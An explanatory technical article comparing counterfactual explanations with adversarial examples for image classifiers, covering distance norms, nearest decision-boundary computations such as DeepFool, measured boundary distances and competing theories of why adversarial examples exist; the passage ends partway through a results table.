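# Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations: Why the Nearest Decision-Boundary Point May Not Show a Meaningful Change

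## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and decision boundaries

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, close to the original, that a model would have classified differently and that is used to explain the model's decision. An adversarial example is an input close to the original that the model misclassifies, although a person would give it the original label. Counterfactual explanations grew out of law and philosophy as a way to tell people why a computer had turned them down, while adversarial examples came from research on the failures of neural networks. For image classifiers, the same search for a nearby input that changes the model's classification can be used to find either one, but it usually finds an adversarial example.

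### Images, scores and boundaries

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 pixels high has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), each an integer from 0 to 255, so its list has 1,440,000 entries. The photograph is therefore a single point in a space of 1,440,000 dimensions, and editing it moves the point. Almost all points in this space are images that look like static. Realistic images lie in a thin region of the space called the data manifold.

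A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for each label it has available. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from Stanford's computer-vision course, work through a toy case: an image of four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the labels cat, dog and ship. Their classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, using different weights for each label. The cat score is

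$$0.2 \times 56 - 0.5 \times 231 + 0.1 \times 24 + 2.0 \times 2 + 1.1 = -96.8.$$

The dog score is highest at 437.9 and the ship score is second, so the answer is "dog". A deep neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with nonlinear steps between them. It also takes pixel values as input and outputs one score per label.

The decision boundary between two labels is the set of inputs at which the classifier is tied between them, so that an arbitrarily small step changes its answer. In the toy case, subtracting the cat score from the dog score gives the equation of the tie:

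$$1.3x_1 + 1.8x_2 + 2.0x_3 - 2.0x_4 + 2.1 = 0,$$

where $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the four pixels. (The ship score must also be lower at that point, or the answer there is simply "ship".) This boundary is flat. A deep network's boundary bends, and no short equation describes it. Either way, some point on the boundary lies closest to any given image. That is the nearest boundary point, and the length of the smallest change that alters the label is the boundary distance. An altered image that actually gets the new label sits a hair's breadth past the boundary.

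### Four ways to measure a change

Which point is closest depends on how distance is measured. The usual measures are norms, which turn a list of changes into one number for its size. Take an image of three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200. Change A adds 3 to the first pixel and subtracts 4 from the third. Change B adds 5 to the second pixel.

| Norm | What it measures | Change A (3, 0, −4) | Change B (0, 5, 0) |
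|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 7 | 5 |
| L2 | Euclidean (straight-line) length | 5 | 5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 | 5 |

Change B is smaller by L0 and L1, change A is smaller by L-infinity, and they tie by L2. So if both changes reached the boundary, the choice of norm would determine which altered image counts as nearer.

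None of the four takes account of what the picture shows. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a woman and three altered copies: one with parts covered, one shifted sideways by a single pixel and one with a colour tint. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original.

### The loan applicant and the closest possible world

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced counterfactual explanations into machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about the European Union's data protection law and the claim that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A modern model may contain millions of interacting variables, and describing them would be of little use to a person whose application it has rejected. They proposed telling her which different facts about her would have led to another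 outcome, without explaining the model's internal workings. In their example, a bank's system rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

In its general form, a counterfactual explanation gives the variable values that led to the model's score and the other values that would have led to a specific different score, with everything else unchanged. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something before they apply again.

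The notion of a smallest change comes from the philosophy of conditionals, chiefly David Lewis's work of the 1970s. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the rule that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed: "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. For the loan, one takes the world most like ours in which the applicant earns £45,000, with her age, debts and bank unchanged, and checks whether she gets the money there. Wachter and colleagues instead fix the outcome, a granted loan, and search for the closest world that contains it. Both approaches depend on what "closest" means, and according to Freiesleben, Lewis conceded that the loosely specified notion of similarity between worlds was the weak spot of his account.

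For a computer the search becomes an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the model, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ the chosen measure of distance. The squared term is zero only when the model gives the desired output, and the distance term grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the squared term gets relative to the distance term. When $\lambda$ is small, the best solution stays close to the original input even though the output is wrong. The procedure solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again, stopping when the output is near enough to the target. It uses the same kind of optimiser that adjusts a model's weights in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the input. Since the search can get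 stuck in a local minimum (a solution better than those near it but not the best overall), Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

They suggest using the L1 norm for $d$, with the change in each variable divided by how much that variable typically varies in the data. The same change therefore adds less to the distance when the variable differs widely from person to person. The L1 norm also tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps the resulting explanation short enough to use.

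They tested how much this choice matters on law-school records. A small neural network predicted students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for the smallest change to a student's record that would make the prediction exactly average. One white student with an above-average prediction had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Using the squared L2 distance on the raw numbers, the search returned a student with an average of 3.5, an exam score of 47.9 and a race of 0.9. When they forced race to be either 0 or 1, it returned a grade-point average of −1.6. The search returned a realistic student, with an average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1, only after they also rescaled each variable by its spread. Even with only three easily understood variables, the nearest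 point could describe someone who could not exist.

### The same search on a photograph

An earlier version of this search used images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a network that recognises objects well can classify a photograph correctly but give a different answer for an almost identical image. They named these images "adversarial examples". The finding contradicted an assumption that had seemed too obvious to check. Since a tiny change to a photograph does not turn one object into another, such a network was expected to give the same answer for every image very close to a photograph it gets right.

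Their method was to take an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and to look for the smallest change $r$ that produces the label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x + r) = l \text{ and } x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the legal range after rescaling. In one of the paper's figures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels a column of different photographs "ostrich", although each looks just like the correctly classified photograph beside it. Szegedy and colleagues picked the examples at random, and report finding a close, hard-to-distinguish adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied.

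Two of their other findings suggest that this is more than ordinary fragility. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. The adversarial versions had far smaller changes and remained easy to read, but the network they were made for classified none correctly. Some adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate set of images, so the effect was not merely an accident of one training run.

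The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda makes GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, label it a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the same illustration. The change raises or lowers pixel values by an amount corresponding to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Because Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the change in advance and took one quickly computed step in a direction that raised the network's error, the altered image is not strictly a nearest boundary point. A shorter step, or one in another direction, might also have changed the label. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same warning about images made this way.

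### A counterfactual by a different name

Szegedy and colleagues could not solve their problem exactly for a neural network, so they folded the condition on the label into the quantity to minimise:

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l),$$

where the loss is large when the network gives label $l$ a low probability. They then searched over values of $c$ for a solution that got the label. Dividing the whole expression by $c$ does not move its minimum, and it leaves the size of the change plus $1/c$ times a penalty for missing the desired label. With $1/c$ in the role of $\lambda$, that has the same form as the objective for the loan applicant. The differences are in the ingredients. One version measures distance by L2 and the other by a weighted L1, and one scores a missed target by the network's training loss where the other uses a squared difference.

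In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) write the search for a counterfactual explanation and the search for an adversarial example as the same problem, which is to minimise $d(x, x')$ subject to $f(x') = y'$, where $y'$ is some label other than the original one. The problem is the same whether the numbers in $x$ are incomes or pixel values, but the difference matters to the person who receives the answer. A borrower can reason about an income of £45,000, while a slightly redder pixel would not tell anyone why a network had labelled a photograph "building".

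Wachter and colleagues saw the overlap from the start. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines an adversarial change as the smallest one that alters the classification, and they commented, "Essentially, this is a counterfactual by a different name." However, they thought the standard work on adversarial examples did not use suitable distances, since it mostly spread small changes over many variables. The altered images also seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images (off the data manifold), so the search had found a nearby point that was not a possible world. They concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations for natural images. Later writers, including Freiesleben, dispute whether the two concepts are the same, but they agree that the same objective can produce either.

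Someone asked how to turn a photograph of a white lab coat into a picture of something else might suggest colouring the coat red. Given a classifier that labels the photograph correctly, a search for the nearest image with a different label returns one that looks the same as the original. If a counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets a different output, as it was for the loan applicant, this image is a better answer than the red coat because it is closer to the original. The problem might be how the search measures distance, its freedom to leave the set of realistic images, or the classifier itself, which may rely on patterns that people do not see. The cause determines whether a better search could find the red coat and, if it could not, what we can learn about the classifier from the nearest boundary point.

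## How the nearest boundary point is computed and how near it lies

For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat, and a one-line formula gives the nearest point on it. The methods for deep networks either apply that formula repeatedly or use a general-purpose optimiser. Both find very small changes, but neither can guarantee that a change is the smallest possible.

### The nearest point on a flat boundary

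Take a classifier with two labels and a single score,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the pixels and $b$ is a constant. The label depends on whether the score is positive or negative, so the boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero. A change $r$ takes $x$ to the boundary if it cancels the score, which means $w \cdot r = -f(x)$.

Many changes do this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of $w \cdot r$ is never more than $\|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, so any change that reaches the boundary has a length of at least $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. Only a change that points along $w$ is that short. Setting $r = t\,w$ and solving for $t$ gives $t = -f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$, and hence

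$$\text{nearest point} = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \text{boundary distance} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Suppose an image has two grey pixels with values 100 and 150, and the score is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 760$. The score is then 140 and the length of $w = (3, 4)$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the boundary lies $140/5 = 28$ units away. The nearest boundary point has pixel values 83.2 and 127.6, and its score is $249.6 + 510.4 - 760 = 0$.

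The nearest boundary point is different under the other norms. L1 distance is the total change across both pixels. Lowering the first pixel by one unit reduces the score by 3 and lowering the second reduces it by 4, so the shortest way to the boundary is to lower only the second, by $140/4 = 35$. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so changing both pixels by the same amount adds no distance over changing one. The shortest way is then to lower both by $140/(3+4) = 20$.

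| Norm minimised | Change to the two pixels | L1 length | L2 length | L-infinity length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, −35) | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| L2 | (−16.8, −22.4) | 39.2 | 28 | 22.4 |
| L-infinity | (−20, −20) | 40 | 28.3 | 20 |

In general, the L1 distance is $|f(x)|$ divided by the largest absolute weight, and the L-infinity distance is $|f(x)|$ divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In a photograph with 1,440,000 numbers, the nearest boundary point under L1 changes one number a lot, while the nearest under L-infinity changes nearly all of them a little. Each number must stay between 0 and 255, so changing only one may not be enough to reach the boundary under L1. The rest of the change then has to come from the number with the next-largest absolute weight.

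With more than two labels, each other label has its own flat boundary with the current one. Computing the distance to each boundary and taking the smallest gives the distance to the nearest one. That boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring label can be closer if its score gap with the current label shrinks faster as the pixels change.

### DeepFool

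DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies this formula to a deep network over and over. It relies on the gradient of each score, a list that records how fast the score rises as each pixel rises. Close to a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. The procedure is:

1. Compute every label's score and its gradient at the current image.
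2. For each rival label, subtract the current label's score and gradient from the rival's. Dividing the size of the score gap by the length of the gradient difference gives the distance to the tie, as it would be if the network were linear.
3. Choose the rival with the smallest estimated distance and move the image to the estimated tie.
4. If the label is still the original one, repeat from the new image.

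The total change is the sum of the steps. Because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2%. For L-infinity, they use the same loop with the L-infinity formula, so every pixel moves by the same amount in each step.

### The nearest change and the gradient

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that for most modern networks the linear approximation is exact over a small region. These networks consist largely of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. For all images that activate the same units, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each score is a linear function of the pixels.

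Let $f$ now be the current label's score minus the nearest rival's, and let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ at $x$. Within the piece that contains $x$,

$$f(x + r) = f(x) + g \cdot r.$$

This is the same as the linear classifier, with $g$ in place of $w$. If the nearest boundary point lies in the same piece as the original image, the smallest L2 change is $-f(x)\,g/\|g\|_2^2$, which is the gradient reversed and rescaled. In that case, we learn nothing about the classifier from the nearest boundary point beyond the gradient and the boundary distance. Saliency maps, heatmaps of how strongly each pixel affects a score, often use much the same numbers.

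When the boundary point lies in another linear piece of the network, the smallest change can differ from the gradient at the input, because the gradient changes between pieces. Elliott and colleagues therefore treat an L2 adversarial change as a slightly more robust estimate of the gradient that partly accounts for these changes.

### Searching over the trade-off weight

The other family of methods includes the searches of Szegedy and colleagues and of Wachter and colleagues, which add a penalty for missing the desired output to the size of the change. On a linear classifier one can work out exactly what such a search returns. Let $s$ be the target score and let $\lambda$ multiply the distance (Wachter and colleagues put it on the other term):

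$$\min_r \; \bigl(f(x + r) - s\bigr)^2 + \lambda \|r\|_2^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\; w.$$

For the two-pixel image with a target of zero, $\lambda = 25$ moves the image exactly halfway to the boundary and leaves a score of 70. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 leaves a score of 5.4, and 0.1 leaves 0.56. The image moves in the right direction at every setting, but it reaches the boundary only in the limit as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Elliott and colleagues avoid this shortfall by aiming at a score past the boundary.

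They also note that varying the weight is a sensible way to look for a small change, because an image that minimises the penalised sum also minimises the miss among all images at least as close to the original. Each value of $\lambda$ corresponds to a ball around the original image, so varying $\lambda$ amounts to searching for a small ball that contains an image with a different label. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) use a recent version of this method in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They minimise the weighted length of the change plus a term that shrinks as the network's loss on the correct label grows, while requiring the label to change and the pixels to stay in range. They set the weight by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of candidate values.

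### Why the answer is only an upper bound

Both approaches follow gradients, which describe the network only around the current image, so they can miss much closer boundary points. In an invented two-dimensional example, the label depends on the sign of $f(x) = x_2 - x_1^2$, so the boundary is a parabola, and the search starts from (0, 9.5). The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool moves straight down and reaches the boundary at (0, 0), a distance of 9.5. But the boundary also passes through (3, 9) and (−3, 9), which are only $\sqrt{9 + 0.25} \approx 3.04$ away.

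A penalty search that starts exactly at (0, 9.5) also goes straight down. If it starts slightly to one side, it can find one of the nearer points, which is why we restart the search from random positions. We can check the answer for a parabola with school algebra, but for a network with hundreds of thousands of inputs, no number of restarts can rule out a nearer point that every run missed.

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe earlier work that turns the search into a convex program, in which every local optimum is also the best overall, or approximates it by such programs. This works for some simpler models, including generalised linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They warn that, in general, a counterfactual need not be unique because there can be local optima. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool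 is greedy and may not converge to the smallest change, although they believe its results are good approximations. Paiton and colleagues call an exact solution for deep networks infeasible.

A measured distance to the boundary is an upper bound on the true distance, as both *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) state. If a search finds an altered image with a new label, the boundary is no farther away than that image. A failed search does not prove that the boundary is far away.

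How loose the bound is depends on the search. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in over 800 configurations, and very few outperformed the rest. Faults in the code kept many from finding better solutions, or from running at all. The network can also hinder the search. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, a search that follows the sign of the gradient performed much worse at points far from the training data, where the network's output hardly changed and the gradient was almost zero.

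### Do explanation methods and attacks return the same point?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, studied how far apart the results of the two kinds of search are, given that their objectives are nearly the same. They used the kind of data that lenders and courts use, and compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with DeepFool and with an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner attack is also a penalty search, but its penalty drops to exactly zero once the label has changed.

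On a linear score with L2 distance, all of these methods move the input along $w$, so their answers can differ only in how far they go. DeepFool goes exactly to the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves by $c\,w$, where $c$ is the weight on its penalty, until it reaches the boundary. For the two-pixel image that happens at $c = 140/25 = 5.6$, and a larger $c$ takes it no farther. The method of Wachter and colleagues stops slightly short of its target, as computed above. If the target is the boundary itself ($s = 0$), its distance from DeepFool's answer is

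$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2},$$

which is the boundary distance times a fraction that vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on these gaps that depend partly on the difference between the target and the original score. They conclude that the answers should be most alike for inputs near the boundary. They also claim exact equivalence at $\lambda^* = \|w\|_2^2/(\|w\|_2^2 - 1)$, but this value results from an algebra error, in which a line of the proof drops a factor of $1/\lambda$. With the factor restored, no positive $\lambda$ gives an exact match, but the answers still match in the limit, so the main conclusion holds.

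Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare two methods that search only among realistic records. C-CHVAE produces counterfactual explanations, and the natural adversarial example method produces attacks. Each uses a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic records, and looks for the smallest change to the code that alters the label. They prove that the two objectives are identical if both methods use the same generative model and C-CHVAE holds no feature fixed. The searches may still stop at different records, but those records are at most $L(r_1 + r_2)$ apart, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the search radii at which the two methods succeeded and $L$ is an upper bound on how far the record can move per unit of change in the code.

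They then ran the methods on three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, with the task of predicting whether they earn more than $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, with the task of deciding on bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). The classifiers were logistic regression and a small neural network. No measured gap exceeded its theoretical bound, though for Adult the bounds were fairly loose. To see whether two methods changed the same features, they ranked the features by the change each method made and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages for the neural networks were:

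| Attack | Wachter and colleagues, COMPAS | Wachter and colleagues, Adult | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial example | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An explanation method agreed closely with an attack when both searched without restriction or both stayed among realistic records, and less well otherwise. The set of inputs a method could search therefore predicted its answer better than whether it was designed to explain or to deceive. The experiments let every feature change, including age and race, which a real explanation for a borrower would usually hold fixed. They also used no images, and the theorems about the gradient-based methods assume a linear score, so the close agreement may not fully carry over to deep image classifiers.

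### Measured distances

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published some of the first systematic measurements of this distance in 2015. They divided the L2 length of each change by the L2 length of the image itself, so that the result does not depend on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and averaged the ratios over the test images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures at 32 by 32, and ImageNet contains photographs, which classifiers usually process at about 224 by 224.

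| Network and images | DeepFool | Penalty search of Szegedy and colleagues | One gradient-sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | not measured | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not measured | 0.047 |

The columns show how much a measured distance owes to the search. For GoogLeNet, the gradient-sign step gave a figure about 25 times DeepFool's. (That comparison is a little unfair to the step, because its size was the same for all images and large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.)

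If the pixel values of a photograph are typically around 128 on the 0 to 255 scale, a ratio of 0.0019 amounts to a typical change of about a quarter of one level per value. Saving the altered photograph as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away much of the change.

The networks in that table are more than a decade old. Paiton and colleagues' measurements are recent, although they used ResNets, a design from 2016. They tested 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures from CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and measured distance by L2. An ordinarily trained network classified 95% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 51% with changes of length 0.1, to 2% with changes of 0.25, and to zero with changes of 0.5, whereas an adversarially trained network still classified 65% correctly at 0.5. For the typical picture, the ordinary network's boundary was therefore between 0.1 and 0.25 away,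 or nearer if the search missed a closer point. If a change is spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 numbers, a length of 0.1 alters each number by about half a level on the 0 to 255 scale, and a length of 0.25 alters each by just over one level.

Paiton and colleagues also searched for the nearest boundary point at right angles to the first direction, then for one at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. Changes of length 0.25 along the tenth direction still cut accuracy to 10%. On the ordinary network, the changes were still not noticeable to the eye by the fiftieth direction. So the nearest boundary point is one of many at a similar distance in quite different directions, and a slightly different search could easily return another.

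Researchers disagree about whether such distances indicate how far to trust a prediction. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) treats them as interpretable only for adversarially trained networks.

Many newer classifiers are built on vision foundation models, large networks that learn general-purpose image features from huge collections of pictures. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that the performance of one such model, DINOv2, held up well under blur, JPEG compression, horizontal flips and conversion to grey. It also reports that performance collapsed under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that searches for the most damaging change within a preset size limit, even when people could not see the change. This result shows that harmful changes exist within that limit, but not how far away the nearest one is.

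## Why the shortest path to another label avoids visible features

Suppose a classifier's decision depends on two numbers. The first, $x_1$, measures something visible, such as how red a garment is. The second, $x_2$, measures a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The score is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_2,$$

the label depends on whether the score is positive or negative, and the input is (1, 0).

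Reaching the boundary by changing only the visible feature means lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0, a distance of 1. The weights (1, 20) have a squared length of 401, so the formula for a flat boundary gives the nearest boundary point as $(1 - 1/401,\ -20/401)$, or about (0.9975, −0.0499), at a distance of only $1/\sqrt{401} \approx 0.05$. The visible feature hardly changes because the faint one has twenty times its weight.

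The faint feature need not matter more in ordinary decisions. If $x_1$ runs from −1 to 1 across real inputs and $x_2$ runs from −0.05 to 0.05, each can move the score by up to 1 in either direction, so the classifier relies on them equally. Rescaling both by their spread, as Wachter and colleagues did with the law-school records, would put the nearest boundary point at (0.5, −0.025), where both features have changed by the same fraction of their range. But if $x_2$ were zero in every real input, the weight of 20 would never affect an ordinary decision. Without rescaling, the nearest boundary point would be the same in both cases. What we can learn about the classifier from that point therefore depends on why the faint direction has so much weight, and researchers have proposed several reasons.

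### Many small changes that add up

In a photograph, no single pixel needs a weight of 20. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear score can move a long way when a great many values each change slightly. If each of $n$ values changes by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score falls by

$$\epsilon\, m\, n.$$

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values. If every weight has size $m = 0.01$ and each value changes by $\epsilon = 1/255$ (one level on the 8-bit scale) in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, or about 5.9. This effect grows with the number of values, while the largest change to any one value stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015. A network can therefore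 withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller change in the right direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of signs had no recognizable connection to 3s and 7s. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable in the same way because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. As evidence, they showed that the same one-step change made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

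In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) found the formal argument unconvincing. They noted that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples, and that the altered 3s and 7s look very different from the altered photographs that fool a deep network.

An invented example shows what the arithmetic leaves out. Suppose a linear classifier separates light grey images, with every value at 0.6, from dark grey ones, with every value at 0.4. It has 150,528 weights of 0.01 and a boundary halfway between the two classes. A light image scores about 150.5, so lowering its score by 5.9 doesn't change its label. To reach the boundary, every value has to fall by 0.1, or about 25 levels, which visibly darkens the image. The number of dimensions and the size of the weights are the same as before, but the scores of ordinary images have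 also grown with the number of dimensions. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) attributes the problem to the direction of the weight vector. Linearity explains how invisible changes can add up, but not why the weight vector doesn't point along the visible difference between the classes.

### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that the path is short because the boundary lies at a shallow angle to the data. In the two-number example, if all real inputs have $x_2 = 0$, they lie on a line. The classifier's boundary crosses this line at the origin, at an angle of about 2.9 degrees. An input one unit from the origin must move one unit to reach the boundary along the line, but only about 0.05 if it can leave the line. A boundary through the origin at right angles to the line would give every real input the same label as before, but leaving the line would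 no longer shorten the path.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) describes this as a tilt of the decision boundary along directions in which the data vary little. Training does not penalise the tilt, because it doesn't reduce accuracy on the training images and may even help fit a few difficult ones. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, counteracts the tilt. Adversarial examples are weakest when the penalty is very strong, and the classifier then comes close to assigning each image to the class with the nearest average image. If the penalty is very weak, the boundary tilts to overfit the training data and strong adversarial examples appear.

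*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that a deep network's decision boundary first moves close to the data manifold and takes on its shape. Further training then forms shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. In this model, the shortest path from a photograph of a cat to the label "guacamole" is a tiny step off the manifold and across the boundary, to an image that gets the label but looks nothing like guacamole.

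They tested this by approximating the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They then ran projected gradient descent in three ways: without restriction, only along the approximate manifold, and only at right angles to it. The right-angle attacks needed changes just 1 to 3% longer than the unrestricted ones, while the attacks along the manifold needed changes several times longer. On CIFAR-10, the changes along the manifold were visibly meaningful. In one, an aeroplane's wings became shorter and its colours more like a bird's.

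| Images | Values per image | Dimensions of approximate manifold | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random change | Same ratio, actual attack | On-manifold distance ÷ free distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the one Shamir and colleagues make. They say that networks develop steep gradients roughly perpendicular to the manifold. But in a space where off-manifold directions vastly outnumber the others, a random change is nearly perpendicular too, and only on CIFAR-10 did the attacks lean further off the manifold than random changes would. The last column adds little independent evidence. On a linear score, confining the search to certain directions lengthens the path by exactly the ratio in the column before it, and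 the measured values nearly match. So the shortest path may leave the manifold simply because that is where most directions lead. (The autoencoders covered only two classes each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and may have overestimated the manifold's dimension.)

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a theorem that explains why training would not change a network's weights in off-manifold directions. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer whose training images all lie in a flat subspace. Each training step adds multiples of training images to a hidden unit's weights. Those images have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random starting value. In the two-number example, if $x_2$ is always zero, every update to its weight is zero.

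They prove that, with high probability, the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ of the network's $m$ hidden units are active and $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions are perpendicular to the data. With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions unused, this comes to about 0.47, whatever the total number of dimensions. They also prove that a small perpendicular change can reverse the label, and that the same change works on many inputs. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large ones, makes the network more robust to such changes.

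The second theorem applies only when the unused dimensions greatly outnumber the hidden units. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values each. If the pictures lay exactly in those 216 directions, the theorem would apply only to networks with at most eight hidden units. But the other 2,856 directions contain the remaining 5% of the variance, so training also adjusts the weights along them, and some of that variation might help predict the label.

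### Faint patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average over real images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called a non-robust feature.

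Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and real inputs have a visible feature $x_1$ equal to the label and a faint feature $x_2$ equal to 0.05 times the label. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly, so training only for accuracy does not favor the visible one. If an adversary can change each feature by up to 0.1, $x_1$ keeps its sign and a magnitude of at least 0.9, but $x_2$ can change sign, for example from 0.05 to −0.05.

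To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on ordinary images.
2. Pick a target label for each training image, and alter the image slightly so that the classifier gives it that label.
3. Relabel the altered image with the target. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

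In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, each original class always got the same target, so that all the dogs might become "cats". The new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images was:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
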